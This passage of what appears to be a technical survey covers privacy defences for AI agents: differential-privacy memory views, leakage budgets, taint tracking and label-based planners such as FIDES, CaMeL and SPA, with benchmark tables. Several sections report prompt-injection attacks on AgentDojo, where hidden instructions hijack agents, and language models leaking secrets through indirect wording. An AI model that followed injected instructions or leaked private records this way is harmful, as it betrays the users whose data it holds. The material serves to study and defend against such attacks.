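Here *u*(*v*) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the view fits the query and the memories, and Δ is the largest amount any score could change if the protected memories changed. If Δ is 1 and ε is 0.667, the best view is at most 1.4 times as likely to be chosen as the worst.

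The software keeps a separate running total of privacy loss for each protected attribute, such as diabetes or debt. Reading a memory that could reveal both adds the privacy loss to both totals. If a read would take any affected total over its cap, the software returns a generic view instead, which adds nothing to the totals.

The paper proves that everything the app sees, over any number of turns, satisfies pure differential privacy with ε equal to the cap, even if the app adapts its questions to earlier answers. The theorem is about the running software and doesn't depend on the model's discretion, but its conditions are demanding. Raw memory may affect what the app can observe only through the random choice of view. The contents of the memories can't influence which ones the software reads, which rules out ordinary relevance search unless that search is also private.

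The researchers tested the system on pairs of synthetic users who differed only in one protected attribute. They used a classifier to predict which of the two users had received a given 16 turns of answers. The results below are for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a cap of 2. The last two columns score how much of the personalisation called for by the user's memories appeared in the answers, and how much appeared that the memories didn't support.

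| What the model received | Classifier's score (0.5 is guessing) | Personalisation the user needed | Unsupported personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic view only | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
| Raw memories | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 |
| *DP-MemView* | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |
| *DP-MemView* without the cap | 0.599 | 0.583 | 0.161 |
| Always the best view | 0.754 | 0.597 | 0.047 |

With *DP-MemView*, the classifier did no better than guessing, while the answers were almost as well personalised as with raw memories. This privacy result is much better than the theorem guarantees, since an ε of 2 still allows an observer's suspicion to rise from 10% to 45%. A better classifier might find a pattern that this one missed.

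The cap allowed only three private choices of view. Without it, the software would have made eight over the 16 turns, for a total privacy loss of 5.33.

Always choosing the best view gave users the most suitable advice, but it has no finite ε. Protecting privacy makes the advice less suitable, partly because some people without diabetes have to receive advice meant for people who have it. If only diabetics received it, the advice would reveal the diagnosis.

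The guarantee also depends on someone listing every memory that could reveal a protected attribute. A policy for Ines would probably list her medical emails as evidence of treatment, but not a parking receipt. If the receipt isn't on the list, the theorem doesn't cover what it reveals.

### One budget for a personal agent

Lin and colleagues extend this idea to an agent that also learns from private data. In their worked example, the agent rewrites its own instructions using a user's past interactions, then reads from memory to book an appointment. Groups of private examples cast noisy votes on the text of several candidate prompts, and a second noisy step chooses the best candidate. The agent then reads memory through *DP-MemView*. The same private fact can influence all three stages, so their costs add up:

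(*K*ε₀ + ε_v + *B*, *K*δ₀)

*K* is the number of private calls used to write the prompts, ε₀ and δ₀ are the costs of each call, ε_v is the cost of choosing a prompt, and *B* is the cap on memory reads. Suppose, for illustration, that each private call costs 0.025, choosing a prompt costs 0.30 and each memory read costs 0.25. An agent that makes eight attempts at each of four prompts and reads memory twice would then spend:

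| Use of private data | Cost in ε |
|---|---|
| Four prompts with eight attempts each | 32 × 0.025 = 0.80 |
| Choosing a prompt | 0.30 |
| Two memory reads | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Total | 1.60 |

If δ₀ is 2 × 10⁻⁸, the total δ is 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. Apart from this δ, an observer's odds can grow by a factor of about five. Retries and rejected attempts count towards the total, because they also use private data.

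The formula is proved for a design, but nobody has yet run the design's three parts together as one agent. The bound covers requests, timing and error messages as long as they depend only on public information and the outputs of the private steps. If the agent consults raw memory even once to choose a slot, the bound no longer applies to what the booking service sees.

#### When a budget is larger than the secret

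*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) shows how a budget can appear to work even when the theorem behind it provides no guarantee. Its system answers questions from private material with help from a cloud model, which receives only the text of the answer. A ledger measures the leakage of each answer in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The researchers planted a code with a million possible values and asked questions designed to extract it. A local model without a budget revealed the code in 47 of 48 cases. The system's main method never revealed it at a budget of either 4 or 16 nats.

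But identifying one code among a million takes only 13.8 nats, so a budget of 16 nats is enough to reveal the whole code. The zero at that setting was observed on 48 questions and is not guaranteed. At 4 nats the theorem applies, but its bound is 0.34, far weaker than the observed result. A budget of 4 nats would also restrict many ordinary answers, since the median answer used 10.

### Chains of agents

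Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use mutual information instead of differential privacy. They consider *N* agents in a line, each with its own secret, where each agent passes its output to the next. If agent *i*'s output reveals at most ε_i about that agent's own secret, they prove that the final output reveals at most this much about all the secrets together:

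2^(*N*−1)ε₁ + 2^(*N*−2)ε₂ + … + ε_*N*

For five agents that each leak at most 0.1 bits, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that downstream agents amplify early leaks, and that designers should protect the start of the chain most strongly.

The doubling may come from the proof rather than the agents. Asif and Amiri already assume that the secrets are independent of one another and that information passes from earlier agents to later ones only along the chain. If the agents' public inputs are also independent of the secrets and of each other, a plain sum is enough to bound the leakage, which gives 0.5 bits for the five agents. The last agent can reveal at most ε_*N* about its own secret. It can reveal no more about the earlier secrets than the previous agent's output did, because information about them reaches it only through that output. Repeating this argument back along the chain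 gives the sum. Asif and Amiri report that measured leakage grows with the length of the chain, which is also consistent with a plain sum.

The assumptions matter more than the choice between these bounds. Suppose one agent encrypts its secret with a random key, and a later agent can read the same key from a shared memory. The first agent's output reveals nothing by itself, but the later agent can decrypt it and put the secret in the final output. The theorem excludes this case by assuming no such side route exists, but many real systems have a shared memory.

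The theorem also assumes that the observer sees only the final output. If one agent sent *R* and the next sent *S* xor *R*, neither message would leak anything on its own, but an observer who saw both could recover *S*. The bound therefore doesn't cover an observer who reads several messages between agents, and El Yagoubi and colleagues found most of their leaks in messages of this kind.

To apply the idea, Asif and Amiri train agents with a penalty for leakage, which a second neural network estimates by looking for statistical links between each output and its secret. In theory, the estimate approaches the true leakage from below, so it will be too low if the network misses a link. A low estimate is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the small ε_i values that the theorem needs. Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even if a rare output reveals the entire secret.

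### Budgeting what an observer can infer

*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) is the most direct attempt to put a privacy budget on an ordinary agent's whole run. Its software intercepts everything the agent sends out, including prompts to a company that runs the model. A small language model marks the sensitive parts of each release and proposes whether to keep each one, make it less precise, replace it with a template, redact it or drop it.

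This model might make mistakes, or an attacker might manipulate it, so it doesn't make the final decision. Deterministic software checks the model's work against a set of rules, looks up the privacy loss assigned to each detail and adds the total to a ledger. If the release would exceed the privacy budget, the software tries a less revealing version or blocks the release.

The costs measure how much a release improves an observer's best guess:

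cost in bits = log₂(probability of the best guess after the release / probability before it)

The software multiplies the bit count of a disclosure by a factor for recipients it trusts less. In Xie and Li's example, an agent with a budget of 4 bits buys a plane ticket. The airline needs the traveller's name (1.2 bits) and date of birth (1.4 bits), which total 2.6 bits and fit the budget. For a less trusted recipient with a factor of two, the same details would count as 5.2 bits and exceed it.

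Xie and Li distinguish what they prove from what they estimate. They prove that the recorded privacy loss never exceeds the budget, whatever any language model does. In 22,585 test runs, the software recorded no case where the loss exceeded the budget. This confirms that the accounting works, but the test results would be the same if every recorded loss were too low.

Whether the budget protects the secret depends on how well the leakage from each release is estimated. For each kind of release, another model or a trained person tries to guess the secret, and the leakage is set using a cautious upper estimate of that guesser's success. A real observer with better background knowledge could learn more. The rule for adding up leakage within a release also assumes that its details are independent, given the secret, unless someone has declared a link between them. The system could therefore underestimate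 what two harmless-looking details, such as a parking receipt and a directory entry, reveal together if nobody thought to link them, and allow their release.

Xie and Li report that the system had lower leakage and higher task success than each of five recent defences on all five of their benchmarks, but made runs 18% slower. This is evidence that such a budget can be useful even without a proof of privacy.

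However, exact details remain a problem. The bit values in the plane ticket example are placeholders, and realistic ones would have to be much higher. If an observer initially considers 25,000 birth dates equally likely, receiving the right one gives them 14.6 bits of information. Under the same assumption, a 4-bit budget doesn't allow the agent to disclose an exact value with more than 16 possibilities. A budget that allowed the airline to receive the traveller's real name and date of birth would also allow many smaller secrets to leak.

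OCELOT protects the traveller's payment details with a separate rule that allows the agent to send the payment token only to the payment processor, however much of the budget is left.

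## How does taint tracking follow data through an agent's run?

Information-flow control applies a rule like the one for OCELOT's payment token to everything an agent reads. Each piece of data has a label that lists who may receive it, and software outside the model checks the label before the agent sends anything out. During a run, taint tracking passes these labels from what the agent reads to what it writes.

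Unlike a differentially private step, this approach gives a permitted recipient the exact value, and the software refuses to send it to anyone else.

### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning set out the standard scheme in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. In their version, a confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read something. The scheme also needs an order and a way to combine labels:

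- The order compares how strict two labels are. A label is stricter than another if it allows only some of the same readers. Data may move to a place with an equally strict or stricter label, so a note for Ines and Paul can go into a file that only Ines can read, but not onto a public web page.
- The join is the label for anything made from two sources. It contains only the people who may read both. If Ines, Paul and Dana may read one document, and Paul, Dana and Lee may read another, only Paul and Dana may read a summary of the two.

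For sets of readers, the join is the intersection:

*L*₁ ⊔ *L*₂ = *L*₁ ∩ *L*₂

Adding a source can therefore shorten the list of readers but never lengthen it.

Agents can also carry integrity labels, which record whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data. These labels are mainly a defence against prompt injection.

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, is the strongest property such a system could have. It requires that changing a secret changes nothing an unauthorised observer sees. Suppose only Ines may see her parking receipt. If someone changed the clinic's address on it to a cinema's and reran the assistant, Paul would have to receive the same messages at the same points in the run.

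### How the label changes during a run

Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES, which manages the exchange between the model and its tools. They start from a simpler planner that tracks labels as follows:

1. The user's request and the standing instructions enter the context. By default, their label is public, meaning that anyone may read them.
2. Each tool result arrives with its own label. For an email, the permitted readers might be its sender and recipients.
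3. The software adds the result to the context and joins the two labels, so the context's label becomes stricter whenever the new result has fewer permitted readers.
4. Whatever the model writes next gets the context's label.
5. Before a tool call runs, the software checks who would receive each argument. If any of them is missing from the argument's label, the call doesn't run.

The fourth rule is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output. The software therefore labels the output as if all of them did. A paraphrase gets the same label as a quotation, without the software having to detect the secret in the text.

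Anything a tool returns or writes inherits the labels of the call and of any data the tool read. An agent therefore can't remove a label from a private document by saving it to a file and opening it again.

### Keeping a record out of the model's sight

Under these rules, a single private record restricts everything the model writes afterwards. FIDES can avoid this by not showing the record to the model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context's, the software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, so the context's label doesn't change.

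The model can still use the variable in a tool call, for example to email its contents to Ines. The software inserts the contents just before the call and checks them against their original label.

When the agent needs to know what a variable contains, FIDES gives it two options. The agent can open the variable, which adds the contents to the context and makes the context's label stricter. Or it can ask a separate model that has no tools a question. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label covers everything the separate model read.

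The software can also restrict that answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of the record, so a designer might declassify it, which means deliberately letting the main model see it without the usual restrictions.

#### A receipt for Ines only

In the original example, Ines had filed her parking receipt with Paul. Suppose instead that the receipt is still in her private mailbox, where only she may read it. Her assistant reads her calendar, opens the receipt, tries to look up the address in the online directory and then writes to Paul. The table shows who is on the context's label after each step.

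| Step | Who may read the new data | Label if the model sees the receipt | Label if the receipt stays in a variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines makes her request | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| The assistant reads her calendar | Ines, Paul | Ines, Paul | Ines, Paul |
| It opens the receipt | Ines | Ines | Ines, Paul |
| It tries to look up the address online | – | Ines (call blocked) | Ines, Paul (call blocked) |
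| It writes to Paul | – | Ines (call blocked) | Ines, Paul (call allowed) |

(FIDES would put the calendar in a variable too. The label changes at that step because the model has to open the calendar to plan the week.)

The lookup fails either way because the address comes from the receipt, and the directory's website isn't on the receipt's label. The assistant therefore never learns that the address belongs to a clinic. A search for travel times to the address would fail for the same reason.

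If the model has seen the receipt, the software blocks even a message to Paul that mentions only Friday, which is over-labelling. If the receipt has stayed in its variable, the model can tell Paul that the review has moved because Ines is busy on Thursday afternoon. If the model then tried to insert the receipt into the message, the receipt's label would apply and the software would block the call.

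Labels wouldn't prevent the original disclosure, because Paul was allowed to read all three records and the check would let the assistant send him the address.

### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It covers the direct movement of data into tool calls, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. For example, if an assistant checks a taxi company's prices only when it finds a medical appointment, the company could learn something from the request even if it contained no private data.

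They consider noninterference too restrictive for agents because, after any step that might read private data, it would essentially rule out every tool that writes somewhere public.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The labels and policies are correct. Costa and colleagues point out that treating an email's sender and recipients as its only readers can be wrong, because someone may have shared it more widely.
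- Nobody unauthorised sees what passes between the agent and the model. The check on tool calls doesn't cover prompts sent to an outside company that runs the model.
- Nobody learns anything from timing or the size of network messages, which the proof leaves out.

The software applies the same check no matter who the model tries to send Ines's receipt to, so the proof holds even if the model tries to leak private data.

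### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The basic planner in the table shows every tool result to the model. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers found AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. The completion rates are averages over the four kinds of task, measured without attacks. All the figures are for GPT-4o.

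| Planner | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack with both planners. Hiding results in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, though FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. A stronger reasoning model, o1, used the variables better, and FIDES's lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

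These results are mostly about hijacking. Nobody attacks Ines's assistant, and the experiments don't measure how often labels prevent an agent from oversharing in ordinary work. The tests included confidentiality checks, but FIDES created variables only for untrusted data. The design also allows a receipt to stay hidden because it is private, as in the example, but the researchers didn't measure how well agents work that way.

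AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy to resist. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) found in *Language-Based Agent Control* that four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack tasks without any policy checks. They therefore simulated a worse case to test their label-based system, ELBA. Whenever part of the agent read a malicious instruction, the software replaced that part's task with the instruction.

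Between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded without checks, depending on the model, and none of the 2,940 succeeded with them. This is better evidence for labels than a test in which the model resists the attacks on its own, because it shows that the checks work even when the model does not resist. The checks again reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Planning before reading

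In FIDES, the model chooses each step after seeing at least part of the earlier results. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the plan from the data more strictly. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it uses two models:

- A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program that lists the tool calls to make. It never sees what the tools return.
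- A quarantined model reads the returned material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date from an email. It can't change the program.

For Ines, the privileged model might write a program that reads her calendar, finds a free slot, moves the review and sends Paul the new time. Nothing in her mailbox could add a step to this program, because the model wrote it before the agent opened the mailbox.

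A fixed plan doesn't guarantee privacy, because the program could still copy an address from the receipt into the message. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it, and checks these labels against a policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang note that these policies can express detailed rules, but that the protection depends on someone writing each one correctly.

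The separation is awkward when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. ELBA handles this by letting the agent start a second, isolated agent. The second agent can read private data and use tools, but its label becomes stricter as it reads. It returns its result sealed, much like a variable in FIDES, and the first agent's label doesn't change. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of the 21 Slack tasks as CaMeL did, and with policies off, about 15% more. The two systems enforced different policies, so the comparison with policies on doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

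### Labels that outlast the run

The assistant's note "Keep Thursdays 2–4 free: clinic" stays protected in later runs only if the software saves the note's label with it in memory, keeps the label when merging the note with others, and restores the label when the note is retrieved.

#### Storing and restoring labels

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, also plans before it reads. It stores the value of each result from a run with a label and a description of what kind of information the value is and which request produced it. When the user makes a new request, the planning model receives only the description. If it identifies the stored result as relevant, it adds a retrieval step to the plan, and the software restores the original label along with the value.

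SPA checks the labels of the entire plan before running any of it, which lets it account for decisions as well as copied data. Suppose a plan sends Paul a fixed sentence only if a private record mentions a clinic. The sentence contains nothing from the record, but receiving it would tell Paul that the record mentions a clinic. SPA gives every step inside the condition the record's label, so it would reject this plan.

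To test memory, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into several requests, so that later requests depended on results from earlier ones. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

| | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, one request | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Tasks completed, several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded, one request | 0.4% | 0.0% |
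| Attacks that succeeded, several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Stored results retrieved when a later request needed them | 95.4% | 89.9% |

The last row, which covers only cases where the earlier request had stored a result, shows that a planner can usually find the right record from its description. Hiding the stored values from the planner lowered task completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%.

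The attack figures are weaker evidence about labels, since almost no attacks succeeded even without the checks, probably because the attacker's text never reached the planner. The 0.2% is about two runs, and AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans. Most rejections came from integrity rules, not confidentiality rules. The experiment shows that labels can survive between requests, but not how much private information they keep from reaching the wrong people.

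#### Binding a memory to its audience

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tests confidentiality directly in a personal assistant that talks to its owner alone, to other people and to groups. Each memory's label is the set of people who were present when the assistant learned it. A memory may enter the model's context only if everyone in the current conversation is in that set. If the software can't tell who is present, it supplies only public memories.

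Suppose Ines mentions the clinic to her assistant in private. The label on that memory lists only Ines, so the memory stays out of the context whenever Paul is in the conversation. If she says something in a meeting with Paul and Dana, the assistant can still use it when it later talks to Paul alone. It couldn't do this if it kept a separate memory for each conversation.

When the software combines several memories, it can keep a separate version for each audience. If the result can't be split this way, its label is the intersection of the original memories' labels. If the software doesn't know where all the parts came from, it doesn't create the merged record.

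Liu (2026) gives an example of that last problem in *Authorization Before Context*. An assistant may keep a summary of everything it has learned about a person across many conversations. If nothing records which conversation each part came from, the software can't check the parts separately, so it withholds the whole summary from everyone but the owner.

An owner can also widen a memory's audience by granting access to a particular group. Separate grants don't combine, so if Ines shares the clinic note with Paul and later with Dana, the assistant may use it with either of them but not in a meeting with both.

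Liu generated 10,000 artificial conversation histories and compared several ways of searching memory. The last column shows how much of the relevant information the first five results included, counting only information the audience was allowed to see.

| Search method | Contexts with a forbidden memory | Relevant permitted information found |
|---|---|---|
| No audience check | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each session | 0% | 74.0% |
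| Search first, then remove forbidden memories | 0% | 97.2% |
| Check the audience before ranking | 0% | 97.2% |

The last row covers 200,000 contexts from two separately built memory stores. Its zero follows from the rule, so it mainly confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. The check also improved the search by 30 percentage points, which is more informative. Without the check, memories about other people took up places in the results. The histories included many such memories by design, so the gain may not carry over to real use.

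Checking the audience before ranking memories had no measurable advantage over removing forbidden memories after ranking. The removal method started with 20 results, and the histories never contained enough distractions to fill all 20.

This protection depends on identifying people correctly. If the software mistakes one person's account for another's, it will follow the rule and still give the memory to the wrong person.

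Liu's system also checks only what enters the context, not the messages the assistant sends. When Ines asks her assistant in private to write to Paul, she is the only person in the conversation, so the rule admits every memory, including the one about the clinic. To check the message to Paul, the agent would also need a check on outgoing calls like the one in FIDES, and the memory's label would have to stay attached until then.

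### Tracking the source or recognising the content

Taint tracking relies on provenance, a history of where data came from and what it affected. A label summarizes this history. If the software blocks a message to Paul, the label shows that only Ines may read the message, but not which private record led to that restriction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, describe a fuller alternative, a graph linking an agent's documents, tool calls, memories and messages. They distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. Privacy depends on influence, because a private record can affect a message that never mentions it.

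A content filter tries to recognise private information in text without using where the text came from. RECONS, Ogundoyin and Ikram's recipient-aware filter, works this way. It looks for sensitive values using fixed patterns, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a language-model judge. It then encrypts, replaces, rewrites or removes any that the recipient is not allowed to have.

RECONS cut the share of unauthorised disclosures that got through from 96.7% to 29.25%. The detector had missed the value in 95.5% of the 10,116 that still got through. In most of the rest, the filter couldn't identify a recipient, because the system records one only for messages between agents and for memory reads.

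The detector was worst at finding information without a recognisable form. The next table shows how often it found a protected value during development, before the researchers tuned it.

| What the detector had to find | Found |
|---|---|
| Names, addresses and amounts | 85.0% |
| Account numbers, dates of birth and other fixed formats | 65.1% |
| Diagnoses, legal strategy and other information that depends on context | 36.0% |
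| Fixed formats in messages between agents | 85.3% |
| Fixed formats in memory writes | 40.5% |
| Fixed formats in tool arguments | 39.2% |

Tuning raised the overall rate only from 62.9% to 66.7%. The detector was least reliable in tool arguments and memory writes, which a test of the final answer also misses.

Labels avoid this problem because they don't depend on recognising private content. If only Ines may read the receipt, a message based on it gets her label whether it contains "clinic", "14 Alder Street" or "the usual place". A filter would probably catch "clinic" and might catch the address, but it would be unlikely to catch "the usual place".

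The evidence that RECONS preserves more authorised disclosures than blanket redaction comes from only 303 disclosures in 10 of the 405 test scenarios. The paper also reports that 0% of these were preserved when no filter was used, which is hard to explain because an unfiltered message should arrive unchanged.

Ogundoyin and Ikram didn't run a label-based system on the same scenarios, so there is no direct measure of how many of the missed disclosures labels would have stopped. Labels would also miss some disclosures. If Ines types her diagnosis into a request and the software labels all requests as public, taint tracking will let the diagnosis go anywhere, though a content filter might recognise it.

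## What can taint tracking not stop, and what does it cost?

Taint tracking blocks some harmless messages and lets through others that reveal secrets. It blocks too much because it assumes everything a model has read influences everything it writes. It lets secrets through because labels follow pieces of data, while an observer can also learn a secret by combining permitted pieces, watching what the agent does, or receiving data that somebody wrongly approved for release.

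### When labels only get stricter

As an agent reads more, the label on its context can become stricter but never looser. Researchers call this label creep. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and one of them, chosen at random, returns a private record. That call and all later ones carry the private label, so on average 52.5% of the calls are labeled private. If four randomly chosen calls return private records, the average is 84%.

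A strict label doesn't block a task if it permits the next recipient, so its effect on task completion depends on the kind of task. Costa and colleagues broke down their AgentDojo results this way, and the table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Kind of task | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
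| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

With checks on, the basic planner lost most of its banking and Slack tasks but no travel tasks. Many travel tools only had to satisfy the confidentiality rule, which the agent never broke. The blocked tasks that the researchers describe broke rules about untrusted data, such as a banking task that required the agent to follow instructions in a file. The policy was meant to block some of these. The table therefore shows that labels can stop an agent from completing many tasks, but it gives little idea of how many tasks an assistant like Ines's would lose with privacy labels alone.

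#### Is the cautious rule necessary?

Dropping a private record's label may be unsafe even when the output never mentions the record. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave seven models a secret and asked them to write about something else. All seven leaked, for instance by using phrases about money in a report on an unrelated topic. When told to avoid any theme associated with the secret, most models scored below chance on the test for leaks. The secret still affected their text, and conspicuously avoiding a subject also gives a clue to it.

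This kind of influence is real but often too slight to matter. Remedies for label creep are meant either to separate slight influence from influence that matters, or to keep private records out of most of the agent's work.

#### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, remove documents that an answer didn't need:

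1. The model answers using every document in its context.
2. The software picks a less strict label and sets aside every document that this label doesn't cover.
3. It measures how probable the model finds the original answer without those documents.
4. If the answer is still probable enough, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents. The software releases only this new answer, with the less strict label.

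The test in the third step is:

*U*(all documents) − *U*(remaining documents) ≤ λ

*U* is the negative of the answer's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and λ is the largest drop in *U* the designer will accept.

The software can select the wrong documents to remove, which makes the new answer worse. The answer's label is still correct, because the model writes the new answer without the removed documents in its input and so can't copy text from them.

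This would help with the over-labelling in Ines's case. When only she could read the receipt, taint tracking blocked even a message to Paul about moving the review to Friday. The software could instead leave out the receipt, find that the calendar supports nearly the same message, and have the model rewrite it from the calendar.

In a test with 14 documents of invented personal details, each with its own label, the method found exactly the right labels, out of 16,384 possible combinations, for 86% of questions. It did less well on pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted. Where a less strict label was possible, the method found it 57% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 39% with a 70-billion-parameter one. These models are old, and the news test concerned trust, not privacy. The method also needs extra model calls, and in the worst case their number grows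 exponentially with the number of documents.

#### Measuring influence in bits

Labels could also record how much a passage influenced an output, instead of only whether it might have. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, slightly change the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measure how far the probabilities of the next word shift. They approximate the model as a noisy channel, which gives a score in bits:

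½ log₂ det(*I* + τ*AA*ᵀ)

The matrix *A* describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the passage, τ is the size of those changes, and *I* is the identity matrix. In one example, an agent that screens job applicants follows an instruction hidden in a CV. That instruction scores 82 bits, the employer's criteria 27 and the rest of the context 16.

A designer can set a threshold and have a second model judge only the high-scoring flows. With this help, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, judged leaks and hijacked actions at least as well as GPT-5.5, at less than an eightieth of the cost. The scores also carried over from small models to much larger ones, which matters when a company doesn't publish its model's internals.

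Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the score doesn't undercount the flow from small changes to a given prompt. The proof doesn't establish noninterference, because it doesn't cover larger changes such as replacing a clinic's address with a cinema's. The score's value in bits also doesn't measure how much an observer learns about a secret. Any threshold lets through flows that fall below it, and these could add up over a run.

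#### Dividing the work among agents

Private records can also stay with one agent while others do the rest of the task. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulation without language models to measure how far this reduces label creep. They generated thousands of artificial tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls, and divided the calls among 5 to 20 agents. An agent that received private material kept the private label for the rest of the task.

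Three changes reduced the share of tool calls with a private label:

- Using more agents helped, because each agent's context is separate.
- Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents helped, for example by having one agent handle all banking.
- Direct links between agents helped, because a message that passes through a coordinator gives the coordinator the private label too. When each task had four sensitive calls, a central coordinator raised the share of labelled calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links.

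But direct links need monitoring. If every agent can message every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

Even the best arrangement left many calls labelled private, because an agent that needs a private result has to receive it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that some labels have to be loosened deliberately. Their measure probably overstates the practical loss, because it counts every labelled call, even when the recipient could legitimately see the data. It also allows only two labels, private and not private, and a list of permitted readers would be less restrictive.

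### When Paul may see every piece

In the original example, the calendar slot and the receipt are open to Ines and Paul, and the directory is open to everyone. The joined label on anything the assistant writes from all three is:

{Ines, Paul} ∩ {Ines, Paul} ∩ everyone = {Ines, Paul}

Taint tracking therefore lets the assistant tell Paul that Ines is at 14 Alder Street on Thursdays. It would also let the assistant tell him that she has clinic appointments, because that conclusion comes from the same three sources. The right label for the conclusion is {Ines}, but no intersection of the three labels produces it.

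More precise tracking wouldn't help, because every label is correct. Even noninterference permits the message, because it prevents data Paul may not see from affecting what he receives, and the assistant hasn't read any such data.

#### Rules about combinations

A rule that covers combinations must account for what an observer already has. Brewer and Nash described one in 1989, the Chinese Wall policy, for firms that advise competing companies. An adviser may start with any company's files but, after opening one bank's files, may not open those of rival banks.

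An agent's software could group the pieces of a secret, record which ones each observer has, and refuse to send the last one. This is difficult in Ines's case because Paul received the receipt through an expenses system that her assistant's software may not monitor, and he can look up the address whenever he likes. Strictly speaking, then, there is no last piece to withhold. A rule could still forbid messages that link the address to the weekly slot, since Paul could learn from such a message that the parking receipt was for a regular visit, without having to make the connection himself.

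A leakage budget, like the one in Xie and Li's OCELOT, fits the problem better than counting pieces of information, but the software needs a good estimate of what Paul would infer from everything he knows.

#### Who would write them?

Ines could write the rules herself, but she probably wouldn't foresee that a parking receipt could reveal her treatment. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone app's developer knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance. But an agent's task is whatever the user types, and it may change halfway through.

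An administrator could forbid any message that combines an address with a regular time, but that rule would also block directions to a weekly meeting. Listing every forbidden combination isn't practical either. The roughly 147 facts about each user in CIMemories form 10,731 pairs and 518,665 groups of three, not counting combinations with information in a public directory.

A language model could propose the rules, but it might mislabel data as secret. All 550 cases that Ogundoyin and Ikram's judge flagged were false positives.

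Two experiments described earlier tested similar rules on agents. Patil and colleagues gave agents a list of sensitive combinations and a shared history of questions. This helped GPT-5 but not Qwen3-32B, probably because the models had to apply the list themselves. OCELOT enforces its budget in code, but someone still has to declare which details are linked. Neither experiment shows that anyone could write an adequate list for an ordinary person's mailbox and files.

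### When the agent's actions give the secret away

An agent can reveal information through its actions without writing any of it down. For example, Ines's assistant never books anything on Thursday afternoons. If it declines Paul's request for that time with a stock phrase, he learns something, even though only Ines may read the receipt and the refusal contains nothing from it. An agent's memories can also reveal information by affecting its behavior, for instance if it stops suggesting Thursdays.

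FIDES's confidentiality rule checks the contents of a tool call but not the agent's decision to make it. The method of Siddiqui and colleagues has a similar gap. If the agent needs the receipt to write the message, the label stays strict and the software blocks the message, so whether Paul gets a message can depend on what the receipt contains.

Girrens and Wang's SPA can label these choices because it has the whole plan before running it. In an ordinary agent, the choice happens inside the model, so the software has no written condition to label.

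#### Looking for influence afterwards

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a system called NeuroTaint that looks for such influence in the record of a finished run. It tracks material from untrusted sources, such as web pages and incoming emails, including material the agent stores in memory and retrieves in a later session. When the agent makes a sensitive call, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint works in two stages:

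1. It compares the call with the source, looking for copied text, shared wording or similar meaning.
2. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, it reports that the source influenced the action.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half the scenarios, untrusted material was meant to influence a sensitive call.

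| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scenarios with real influence | 92.1% | 50.5% |
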